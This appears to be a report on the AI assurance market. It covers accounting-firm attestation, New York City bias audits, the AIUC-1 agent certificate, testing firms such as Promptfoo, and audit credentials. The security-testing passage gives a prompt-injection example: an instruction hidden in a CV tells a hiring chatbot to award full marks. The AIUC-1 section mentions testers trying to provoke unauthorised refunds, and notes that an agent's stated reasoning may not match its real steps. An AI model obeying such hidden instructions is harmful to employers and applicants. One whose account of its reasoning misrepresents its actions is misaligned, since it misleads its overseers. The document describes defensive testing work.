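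The accountant needs more evidence than the statements of the company's staff. EY lists process documentation, internal control testing and evidence-based verification among the core skills of its assurance staff, and this work requires all three. If the company released 12 versions, the accountant can compare the date of every bias test with the release log and repeat a few of the tests. If applicants disputed 3,000 scores, the accountant will probably check a sample.

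A sample is more likely to include common failures than rare ones. If staff ignored 10% of the disputes, a random sample of 25 would include at least one failure about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). If they ignored 2%, or 60 applicants, it would include one only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁵).

The company might release version 7 two days before its bias test, which the version then passes comfortably. A model tester would have no complaint, but the accountant would treat this as a failure of the control, because the company said it tested before release. The accountant would record the exception and decide whether it is serious enough to change the opinion.

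That opinion depends on the level of assurance. In an examination, which gives reasonable assurance, the accountant says whether the claim is fairly stated. In a review, which gives only limited assurance, the accountant reports finding nothing to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. US standards have not allowed limited-assurance reviews of internal controls, so an American firm would normally do an examination here. International standards allow limited assurance more widely.

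The final report identifies the claim, the period, the criteria and each side's responsibilities, and gives the accountant's opinion. It does not cover version 13, which was released in July, outside the period. The accountant might issue a clean opinion, a qualified one ("except for the release of version 7"), an adverse one or none at all. A Type 2 SOC report also lists the tests and their results.

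The same accounting firm could do three quite different jobs for this company:

| Service | What the firm does | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Designs a bias test and a release procedure | Recommendations |
| Model testing | Runs matched applications through the chatbot and compares the scores | A measurement of how the chatbot behaved |
| Attestation | Checks whether the company followed its stated procedure from January to June | A formal opinion that it can show to customers |

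Attestation can include model testing as evidence, and attesting to a claim about a model's scores would require such testing. But an accountant can give a clean opinion on well-run controls around a mediocre chatbot if the company made no claim that the chatbot performs well.

EY's *AI assessments* (2025), a joint paper with two accountants' bodies, ACCA and the International Federation of Accountants, similarly separates governance reviews, checks of conformity with rules, and performance measurements. AI assessment schemes vary widely in the evidence they require and the qualifications of their assessors, according to Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI*. Accountancy Age's *EY and ACCA urge stronger AI checks to bridge trust gaps* (2025) reported that a shortage of qualified providers makes the problem worse, and that EY and ACCA want policymakers to help build capacity.

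### The standards behind the report

American accountants would do the chatbot job under the AICPA's attestation standards. Section AT-C 105 contains the common rules, 205 covers examinations and 210 covers reviews. According to the compliance company CertPro (2026), the AICPA is revising all three and took comments until 30 June 2026. Much of the rest of the world uses the IAASB's ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. KPMG's *Reimagining Controls Assurance with AI* (2026) lists the UK version, ISAE (UK) 3000, alongside SOC 1, SOC 2 and ISAE 3402, an international standard for reports on controls at service companies.

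None of these standards is specific to AI, so an accountant can use the same procedure for a chatbot supplier, a payroll company or a data centre. A firm can also follow every step without having anyone who understands the model. The standards do require the team to have the right expertise, which for a complicated system may include knowledge of AI algorithms, according to Accounting Today.

A licensed accountant who signs an attestation report under these standards has to meet professional rules on evidence, competence and independence, and can face discipline for breaking them. An unregulated consultant doesn't have these obligations. Anyone can give an "opinion" on an AI system by filling in DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a free template that relies on interviews and documents.

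Discipline doesn't guarantee quality, however. Accountants have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that a push for "fast and easy" SOC reports in high volumes could damage the reports' quality and objectivity. A rushed SOC report on an AI company would have the same problem, and the company's customers might not notice.

### Is this sustainability assurance again?

When companies began to publish environmental and social data, the Big Four offered assurance on it. Consultancy.uk's *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025) suggested that the firms may be repeating that move with AI, again preparing for regulation that will bring them customers.

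The comparison works well for the method. An assurance provider checking a company's carbon emissions also starts with a claim, picks criteria, tests how the company collected its data and reports with reasonable or limited assurance. The profession groups such subjects together. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* gives sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity as examples of growing demand, and links the growth partly to new regulation.

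Sustainability assurance is further along than AI assurance, though. The AICPA has proposed dedicated attestation sections for sustainability information (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections*). The proposal has no such sections for AI, although the AICPA refers generally to "other emerging areas of assurance", which could include AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*).

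AI is also awkward to audit once a year. A company's emissions figure for 2025 will change only if it is corrected, whereas a chatbot can change whenever its supplier edits the instructions or the developer updates the underlying model. Last year's audit opinion may therefore describe a product that no longer exists. Accountants can respond by examining how the supplier manages changes, or by testing more often.

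The comparison with sustainability assurance is weakest as a forecast of revenue. That market grew partly because laws required companies to publish reports and, in the EU, to have them checked. The EU then exempted most of the companies it had first meant to cover, which shows how quickly demand created by law can shrink. Few laws so far require outside assurance for ordinary uses of AI, and even the EU AI Act lets suppliers of hiring tools assess themselves. The Big Four are therefore relying on customers who want assurance without being required to get it, or on laws that have not yet been passed.

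Audits of online platforms may be a closer precedent for audits of frontier developers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo annual independent audits, an example cited by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy. In these audits, outside firms judge whether large technology companies meet non-financial duties set by law. If a law set equally firm criteria for frontier audits, the work would suit accounting firms much better than deciding whether a model is safe.

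### Advising, selling and auditing at once

The Big Four earn a lot from the AI boom, but only a small part of that can come from checking AI. Consulting brings in almost half of global revenue at EY, KPMG and PwC, and nearly two-thirds at Deloitte, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026). The firms increasingly use AI agents to run whole functions for clients, such as finance or anti-money-laundering checks, under multi-year contracts. "You become part of the fabric of their operation," an EY executive told Bloomberg. Such close involvement, though attractive to a consultant, seriously conflicts with the independence an auditor needs.

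The Big Four also work closely with technology companies. EY built its new audit system on Microsoft's platforms, and KPMG uses technology from Microsoft, Google, ServiceNow and Cranium in its AI services. Deloitte helps large cloud companies build controls into their AI products. PwC announced in May 2024 that it would resell ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. One firm could therefore advise a client to adopt AI, sell it the software, help run its recruitment and offer assurance on the result.

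Accountants have independence rules based on the idea that auditors should not check their own work, make decisions for the client or depend on the client's success.

The strictest independence rules apply to audits of listed companies' accounts. US law bars a listed company's auditor from designing the company's financial information systems or acting as its management, and requires the audit committee to approve other permitted services in advance. Securities rules also prohibit most business partnerships between auditor and client. A firm that runs a listed company's finance department with AI agents therefore can't audit that company's accounts. EY can sell far more to companies it doesn't audit, a difference reflected in its phrase "audit and non-audit clients."

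The rules for attestation on other subjects are narrower. Under the AICPA's ethics code, the accountant must generally be independent of the party responsible for the subject of the report. Other work for that client is mainly a problem when it relates to that subject. A firm might prepare the chatbot company's tax return and still examine its bias testing. The Journal of Accountancy reported that clarified independence rules for these engagements would take effect on 15 June 2026. International ethics rules take a similar approach to assurance work outside financial audits.

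These rules leave gaps that matter for AI. If PwC examined the supermarket's controls over a ChatGPT-based tool, the supermarket would be the responsible party, so PwC's income from reselling ChatGPT would not necessarily break the rules, even though a critical report could hurt those sales. The rules also have little effect on a firm's general interest in wider AI adoption. And the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial audits.

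A firm can reduce these risks by separating its teams, turning down work and disclosing its relationships, but outsiders may still be sceptical. Consultancy.uk notes that the Big Four have been heavily criticised for selling clients both accounting and advice, and that their partnerships with large providers of AI tools could raise doubts about their independence. Critics can at least hold the firms to their profession's rules, while many other AI assessors have no professional standard of independence to meet. NTIA describes it as "relatively uncontroversial" that auditors' independence should be measured against such a standard.

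### No public audit of a frontier safety framework

No Big Four firm is publicly known to have audited a frontier developer's safety framework, though frontier developers certainly buy ordinary services from large accounting firms. A Big Four firm may have done such an audit privately, but several unannounced audits would be surprising, because both the firm and the developer could use the audit as a selling point.

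The lack of criteria is one obstacle to frontier AI audits. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous frontier audit in September 2026. A developer's own framework could supply criteria for some claims. An accountant could check whether the company ran the tests it promised before a release, whether the right executive signed off, and whether the board saw the results. These checks all concern records and controls.

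A full frontier audit would also have to judge whether the tests would reveal a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, and it is hard to see how accountants could do that alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs experts to match every role on the development team. A Big Four firm would have to recruit these scarce experts or work with a technical evaluator. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, also argues for combining accounting and technical expertise, though she has an interest in the argument because her firm competes for this work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points to an early example for ordinary AI agents, in which the AICPA pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification.

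The Big Four may soon have a chance to audit AI labs. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). EY is already giving company boards guidance on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). But the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, as Desai points out. Both a Big Four firm and a small evaluator with no professional independence rules could therefore qualify.

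## Specialist AI audit, testing and certification companies

Specialist companies earn most of their income from AI assurance, so their products are a better guide to what customers will pay for than the Big Four's are. DSIT counted 84 specialist companies in the UK, and some of the best-funded are American.

The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, divides sellers into four groups: policy and compliance, technical assessments, assurance and auditing, and consulting. Only the assurance and auditing group is defined by independent checks, and IAPP notes that many companies work in several groups. The specialists are simpler to sort by what the customer receives, which may be an audit report, a list of security weaknesses, an organised file of evidence, or a certificate that can come with insurance.

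### What the specialists sell

Bias and compliance auditors check whether a system treats groups of people differently and whether its use is lawful. Two of the best known are ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil in 2016, and BABL AI, founded in 2018. Both are small consultancies that have grown without large venture rounds. They draw their criteria from discrimination law, rules such as New York City's, and fairness questions they settle with each client.

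The scope of such an audit matters as much as its result. In 2021 the video-interviewing company HireVue publicised an ORCAA audit that covered only its ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Many readers probably took it as a verdict on the whole product. Desai warns that customers mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), based on UK regulators' interviews with assurance providers, found that many providers also offer fixes for the weaknesses they identify, and that larger providers are generally more involved in making those fixes. Some providers said that large firms may lack expertise in niches such as recruitment algorithms, which leaves room for specialists. Auditors can find it hard to get access to a system because the client often gets its AI from another company. Some auditors second their staff to the client's team,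 and others have the client include audit access in its contract with the supplier.

Security testers attack a system to find out what goes wrong. If the supermarket's recruitment chatbot reads CVs, a tester might hide an instruction in one of them telling the model to award full marks, an attack called prompt injection. Promptfoo, founded in 2024, makes software that automates thousands of such attempts and scores the replies. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported 130,000 active developers a month, users at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and a staff of 23. Mindgard, which grew out of Lancaster University in 2022, sells similar tests. Testers usually judge a system against public catalogues of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10, and the customer's own rules about what the system may do.

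Some companies sell software that organizes the evidence for an audit. Drata, founded in 2020, connects to a company's systems, checks that controls such as access limits are switched on, and stores the proof for an auditor. Credo AI, also founded in 2020, keeps inventories of a company's AI systems and maps them to laws and standards. These products can save weeks of work, but the customer decides what to put in them, and someone else still has to judge the result.

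The newest group of companies combines assessment with insurance. The Canadian company Armilla assesses a model and arranges cover for losses if the model later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco, has also written its own standard.

| Company | Founded | Funding | Customers | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | 2016 | No large venture round | HireVue | Discrimination law, questions agreed with the client |
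| BABL AI | 2018 | No large venture round | Employers and hiring-software suppliers | New York City's rules, EU AI Act |
| Mindgard | 2022 | $8 million round in 2024 | Companies deploying AI | MITRE ATLAS, OWASP |
| Promptfoo | 2024 | $18.4 million round in 2025 | Over a quarter of the Fortune 500 | OWASP, the customer's own rules |
| Credo AI | 2020 | $21 million round in 2024 | Mastercard | EU AI Act, NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 |
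| Drata | 2020 | $200 million round in 2022 | Companies preparing for audits | SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 |
| AIUC | Launched 2025 | $15 million seed round in 2025 | KPMG, BlackLine, Fieldguide | AIUC-1 |

The largest sum in the table went to a software company whose main business is ordinary security compliance. Selling software to one more customer costs little, whereas a bias auditor needs more staff for every new client.

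### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first to create a market for AI audits by law. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

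The audit centres on a number called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Suppose the supermarket opens a New York store, and its chatbot shortlists applicants as follows (a real audit would cover more groups):

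| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |

Women have an impact ratio of 0.88 compared with men, and Black applicants have 0.84 compared with white applicants. Both figures are above 0.8, the level below which US regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination. But Black women have a ratio of 0.70, which an auditor would have missed by calculating ratios only for sex and race separately.

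For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score and calculates the share of each group above it. But if recruiters interview only the top 5% of applicants, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of getting an interview.

The law sets no pass mark, so it would let the supermarket publish the 0.70 and go on using the chatbot, although publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination. The required calculation is therefore closer to an evaluation than to an accountant's audit, because the auditor measures the ratios without having to judge whether they are acceptable. The law also doesn't require testing for age or disability bias, so a chatbot that marked down every applicant over 50 could still have perfect ratios.

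Few employers seem to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose recruiters can overrule the software might conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't check whether that conclusion is right.

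*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. New York City did little to settle such questions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

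In 2024, providers interviewed by the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) named the New York law and the EU AI Act as growing sources of demand. They also worried that standards without enforceable regulation turn assurance into a box-ticking exercise. New York had such regulation and specified the audit calculations in detail, but employers could easily avoid the requirement, and the city made little effort to find those that did. A bias auditor planning its staffing around a new law should pay more attention to the enforcement budget than to the number of employers the law appears to cover.

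### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as issuing refunds or changing records, as well as producing text. A company that wants to sell an agent to a bank has to persuade the bank that the agent won't take actions it shouldn't. AIUC launched in July 2025 to sell that assurance. Its certificate, AIUC-1, covers one identified agent system.

Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's fund NFDG led AIUC's $15 million seed round, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested, according to FinTech Global's *AI underwriting firm AIUC raises $15m to boost adoption* (2025). The founding team had worked at Anthropic, McKinsey and METR. According to Schellman, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the US research organisation MITRE.

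LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out the 49 controls in the January 2026 version:

| Category | Controls | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Limits on the data an agent collects, protection against leaks between customers |
| Security | 9 | Outside testing with attacks, filters on inputs, limits on what the agent can reach |
| Safety | 12 | A list of risky outputs, tests before release, outside tests for harmful and off-topic replies |
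| Reliability | 4 | Safeguards against invented facts and unauthorised actions, outside tests of both |
| Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, a named person for each major change, activity logs, telling users they are dealing with AI |
| Society | 2 | Guardrails against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |

Only six of the 49 controls require testing by a qualified third party. The others ask for policies, safeguards, records and internal tests, much of which would be familiar to a SOC 2 auditor. The six set AIUC-1 apart from a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 because they require someone to try to make the agent misbehave. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that documents alone can't satisfy the security, safety and reliability categories. Mindgard sells the tests and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but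 the text of the controls supports it.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives an example of how the controls fit together. In the example, the risk is that an agent issues an unauthorised refund. The company first shows how it has restricted the agent to approved tools, then shows its limits on the number or value of transactions and provides a record of the agent's past actions. Depending on the use, a human may also have to approve sensitive payments. A tester next tries to get the agent to make unauthorised refunds or reach restricted data. The report gives the findings, the company's fixes and the results of a retest. The bank then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

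AIUC recommends relying on records of what an agent did rather than on its written reasoning, which may differ from the steps the model really took. This is sensible advice for any auditor of agents, since a log showing a £900 refund, for example, is better evidence than the agent's explanation of it.

AIUC-1 requires testers to look for biased outputs, but none of its controls prescribes a calculation like New York's impact ratio, so the supermarket's supplier could hold an AIUC-1 certificate and still need a separate bias audit.

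### Retesting every three months

Certification involves a yearly review of controls and quarterly red teaming, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that the tests draw on thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG (2026) announced that its interviewing agent went through more than 900 technical tests for problems such as invented facts and prompt injection. The number of tests is hard to interpret without the pass mark, because passing 900 easy tests would be weaker evidence than passing 50 difficult ones.

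Quarterly testing is a clear improvement on an annual audit for a product that changes all the time, but it still leaves gaps. If a supplier swaps the underlying model at a random point in the quarter, the new version will run for about six and a half weeks on average before the next outside test. The standard reduces this risk by requiring the supplier to run its own tests before major changes. AIUC also told the Financial Stability Board that a change of model, instructions, tools or permissions should lead a financial institution to reassess the affected parts. A buyer should ask whether such changes lead to a reassessment under its supplier's certificate in practice.

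### Who does the checking, and who pays for a failure

AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, accredits the outside auditors who check the controls, runs the recurring technical tests itself, and issues the certificate after reviewing the file. It also offers the insurance. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, an international body writes the standard, separate companies certify against it, and national accreditors check those companies.

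AIUC doesn't build the agents, so it is a third party under NIST's definition. But it earns more when more companies get certified, and no outside body seems to oversee it as UKAS oversees British certifiers. The Cloud Security Alliance lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, which makes them easier to find, but it also helped develop the standard. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's test scenarios miss a type of attack, every agent it has certified may be vulnerable to that attack.

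AIUC offers liability insurance to AI suppliers and their customers, and the price and availability of the cover depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that insurers can require certain steps before certification.

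Suppose a refund agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and the premium has to be higher than that to cover the insurer's other costs. If a spending limit cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $5,000. The insurer can then offer a discount of up to $15,000 without being worse off, which gives the supplier a reason to install the limit. An insurer that also certifies companies has a reason to be strict, because it would have to pay more claims if it certified careless ones.

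This works only to the extent that the insurer's own money is at stake. If AIUC arranges policies and other insurers carry most of the losses, it has less incentive to be strict. The 2% is also hard to estimate, because agents are new and there are few past claims. Insurers also price only the harms that lead to claims. An older applicant who never learns that a chatbot marked her down won't make a claim, so the premium gives the supplier little reason to treat her fairly.

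Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, goes much further, saying that "the premium becomes the audit". However, an insurer can set a premium without examining the agent closely, for instance by capping the payout at a small sum and excluding the worst cases. Anyone who relies on a supplier's insurance should therefore read its limit and exclusions, as Neely also advises.

### Does any of AIUC-1 come from frontier safety frameworks?

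Almost none of the specialist companies' work appears to be tied to frontier safety frameworks. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the frameworks that AIUC-1 puts into practice include ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10. All four are enterprise frameworks or security guidance.

The two controls in the "society" category come closest to frontier developers' safety policies. They require guardrails against using an agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which those policies also typically cover. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, because founders who had worked at Anthropic and METR would have known the policies well.

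AIUC-1's method is quite different, however. It has no capability thresholds, no assessment of the most dangerous thing a model could do, and no conditions for halting a model's development. It calls for guardrails regardless of the model's abilities. One security control protects the environment where a model runs, but its purpose is broader than preventing the theft of a frontier model's weights.

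Another control requires checks on the company that supplies the underlying model, covering data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance. The checks do not cover whether that company has a frontier safety framework or follows it. If Anthropic or OpenAI abolished its framework, a certified agent built on its model would still meet all 49 controls as written.

A model developer that dropped its safety framework could indirectly create more testing work for AIUC and its auditors. A small supplier probably relies on the developer's built-in refusals for much of its protection against weapons-related requests. If the developer also weakened those refusals, the supplier would have to add its own guardrails, and these would need testing.

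AIUC updates the standard often and released a newer version on 15 July 2026, so this could change. A future version might, for example, ask for extra safeguards when an agent runs on a model above a certain capability threshold, which would make it depend on the developers' frameworks in a way that the January version doesn't.

### Accountants join in

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "First" and "comprehensive" are marketing words, and both partners gain if buyers come to expect the combination. But the offering solves a real problem, because each half covers something the other leaves out.

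| | SOC 2 examination | AIUC-1 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's controls over security and other chosen areas | One AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who reaches the conclusion | An independent accountant | AIUC, using an accredited auditor's work and its own tests |
| Result | A formal opinion | A certificate |
| Frequency | Usually yearly | Yearly review of controls, tests at least every quarter |
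| Who sets the criteria | The AICPA | AIUC |

For the supermarket's chatbot, the SOC 2 report would show whether the supplier controls access to applicants' records, while the AIUC-1 tests would show whether an applicant could trick the chatbot into revealing them. A buyer should read the two results separately, even if they arrive together.

The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, the accountants' half of the package, and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Suppliers that buy the package now may have to adjust to new SOC 2 criteria as well as AIUC's frequent updates.

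Schellman, a top-50 American accounting firm that focuses on technology, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. It also sells SOC reports, ISO certifications, and FedRAMP and HITRUST assessments. Desai, its chief executive, called the joint offering "a promising step", and her firm is well placed to sell both parts. Sensiba, another accounting firm, became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November (Sensiba, 2026). Aprio was accredited in July to certify organisations against an international AI governance standard, presumably ISO/IEC 42001 (O'Bannon, 2026).

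These firms share features with both specialists and accountants. They are much smaller than the Big Four, but they already have clients who need a SOC report every year, and they can offer those clients AI certification as an addition. They also follow professional independence rules that a start-up would lack.

Certificates have created work for the software and testing companies too. Drata announced in *New Framework Support* (2026) that its product would help customers prepare for AIUC-1, and Mindgard offers a six-question self-check with a link to its own tests. Early customers for the certificate include companies that serve accountants. Fieldguide, which makes software for audit firms, earned its certificate by May 2026, and BlackLine, which makes accounting software, followed in November. BlackLine described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the certificate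 (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). It is easy to be first in such a narrow category, and the advantage will fade if competitors also get certified.

### Larger funding rounds

Investors are putting more money into the sector. Geordie AI raised $30 million in May 2026 for software that monitors and governs a company's AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*). That is twice the $15 million AIUC raised in its seed round ten months earlier. Neely wrote in September that AIUC had raised $40 million, citing a podcast interview with Kvist. The post doesn't make clear whether that figure includes the seed round, and the company's own announcements would be a more reliable source.

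Most funding for "AI governance" isn't going into independent checks. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI governance market* lists rounds from early 2025 to early 2026, and nearly all the companies on it sell software for controlling or testing AI. AIUC is the only one it describes as offering standards, audits and insurance. A company that blocks an agent's bad actions as they happen works for the agent's owner and doesn't give the owner a report to show to anyone else, though it may well do more for safety than an annual audit. Growth in this funding is therefore poor evidence of growth in third-party assurance.

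### When an AI developer buys a tester

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for workplace agents, which is unrelated to frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI did not disclose the price. Promptfoo was valued at $119 million after its 2025 funding round, according to PitchBook data cited in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). The same data put the round at $22 million, more than the $18.4 million Promptfoo had announced.

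The announcements confirm an agreement but not its completion, which was subject to the usual closing conditions. The deal has probably gone through. In June, OpenAI began winding down its own Evals product and recommended that its users move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026).

The purchase affected Promptfoo's independence more than its product. Before it, a bank comparing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could use a testing tool from a company that sold none of them. Now OpenAI owns the tool. Even without rigging any results, OpenAI could, for instance, have its engineers work on tests for its own platform first and let those for Google's models go out of date. Customers might also hesitate to use a hosted service if it gave a company that sells them AI a list of their security weaknesses.

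Promptfoo has some protection against this. Its founders promised to keep the core tool open source and to keep supporting many providers. Anyone can check open-source code for unfair scoring and make a separate copy if the original gets worse. Customers also run the tool themselves, so Promptfoo was never an outside auditor. An independent auditor can still use the tool by choosing the tests, rerunning them and checking the scores, just as a financial auditor uses a client's accounting software.

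A buyer who wants an assessor's opinion rather than a tool would have more to worry about. If OpenAI bought a company that certified agents built on OpenAI's models, the certificate would become a first-party claim, even if the staff were honest, and a promise about open-source code would not change that. Desai advises assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, which would help a buyer spot the problem, but the buyer would still have to change assessors to remove it.

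Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that companies using several models may switch to neutral alternatives such as Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. Two of those three are no longer independent either, because security companies bought them in 2025. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Zscaler bought SPLX. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, an early specialist in testing AI models, in 2024.

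For a customer who wants to compare models, a security company is a better owner of a testing company than a model developer is, because it has no model of its own to favour. But security companies usually sell products that block attacks, so they profit when their testers find problems those products can solve. This gives the testers a reason to find too many problems, or at least to recommend the parent company's product as the remedy. That bias could be expensive for the customer, but it is less dangerous for the people an AI system might harm than a developer-owned tester's incentive to find too few problems.

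## Professional credentials in AI governance and audit

A buyer who can't judge an assurance firm's methods may look at its staff's qualifications instead. There are three main kinds of credential. IAPP offers a general certificate in AI governance. ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers certificates for experienced auditors and security managers. Several competing issuers offer "lead auditor" certificates in ISO/IEC 42001. None of these credentials is a licence, so people can sell AI audits without holding any of them.

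### Entry, exams and prices

IAPP began training people for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate in 2023. The exam followed in April 2024, at $649 for members and $799 for non-members (IAPP, 2024). Open Exam Prep's *200+ Free AIGP Practice Questions* lists the same prices for 2026. The exam has no entry requirements, according to *What is AIGP*, a guide from the training company Training Camp.

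IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. According to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, the exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of them scored. One sample question asks for the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, and its four options include calculating return on investment and listing the system's design components. A lawyer with no technical background could probably pass. That suits a certificate for people who write AI policies and approve purchases, but it is a low standard for someone who will audit a model.

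ISACA's certificates are for people who already hold a related qualification. Its AI audit certificate, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), opened in May 2025 to holders of ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) credential, certified internal auditors, and American certified public accountants. Two months later, ISACA accepted six more credentials, according to its announcement *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. Every CISA holder qualifies, while holders of the other credentials need a role in IT audit or advice, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

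The AAIA exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and costs $459 for members and $599 for others, according to ISACA's candidate guide. Holders must then complete ten hours of AI education a year, keep their original credential active and pay an annual fee, which ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* lists as $20 or $35. The education hours can also count towards other ISACA certificates, so renewal may take a working CISA holder little extra time.

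In August 2025 ISACA added a certificate in AI security management (AAISM), open to people who hold either the CISM or the CISSP, both established security credentials. Training Camp's *What is AAISM* gives the same price and exam length as for the AAIA. ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* reports that a third certificate, on AI risk, followed in 2026.

An ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor runs the team that examines an organisation's AI management system. PECB, a company that develops training courses and certifies people, is one issuer of the credential. Its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* requires five years of work experience, including two in AI management, two professional references and 300 hours of audit activities (about seven and a half full-time weeks). Internal audits count towards those hours. Candidates who skip the training course pay $1,000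 for the exam and $500 to apply for the certificate.

PECB's exam is open book, and candidates can bring a copy of the standard. It has 80 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%, or 56 correct answers, according to *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor*, a course page from the training provider Digicomp. Each question has three options, so a candidate who knows 44 answers (55%) and guesses the other 36 would get 12 guesses right on average and reach exactly 56. That candidate has a reasonable chance of passing, which makes the experience requirement the more demanding part of the credential.

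| | AIGP | AAIA | AAISM | PECB lead auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI governance | AI audit | AI security management | Audits against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Entry requirements | None | An accepted audit or accounting credential | CISM or CISSP | Five years' work, 300 hours of audit activities |
| Exam | 100 questions, 2¾ hours | 90 questions, 2½ hours | 90 questions, 2½ hours | 80 questions, 3 hours, open book |
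| Price (members / others) | $649 / $799 | $459 / $599 | $459 / $599 | $1,000 exam plus $500 application |
| Renewal fee | $250 for two years, or IAPP membership at $295 a year | $20 / $35 a year | Annual fee | $120 a year |
| Continuing education | 20 credits | 10 hours a year on AI | 30 hours over three years on AI | Hours vary by grade |

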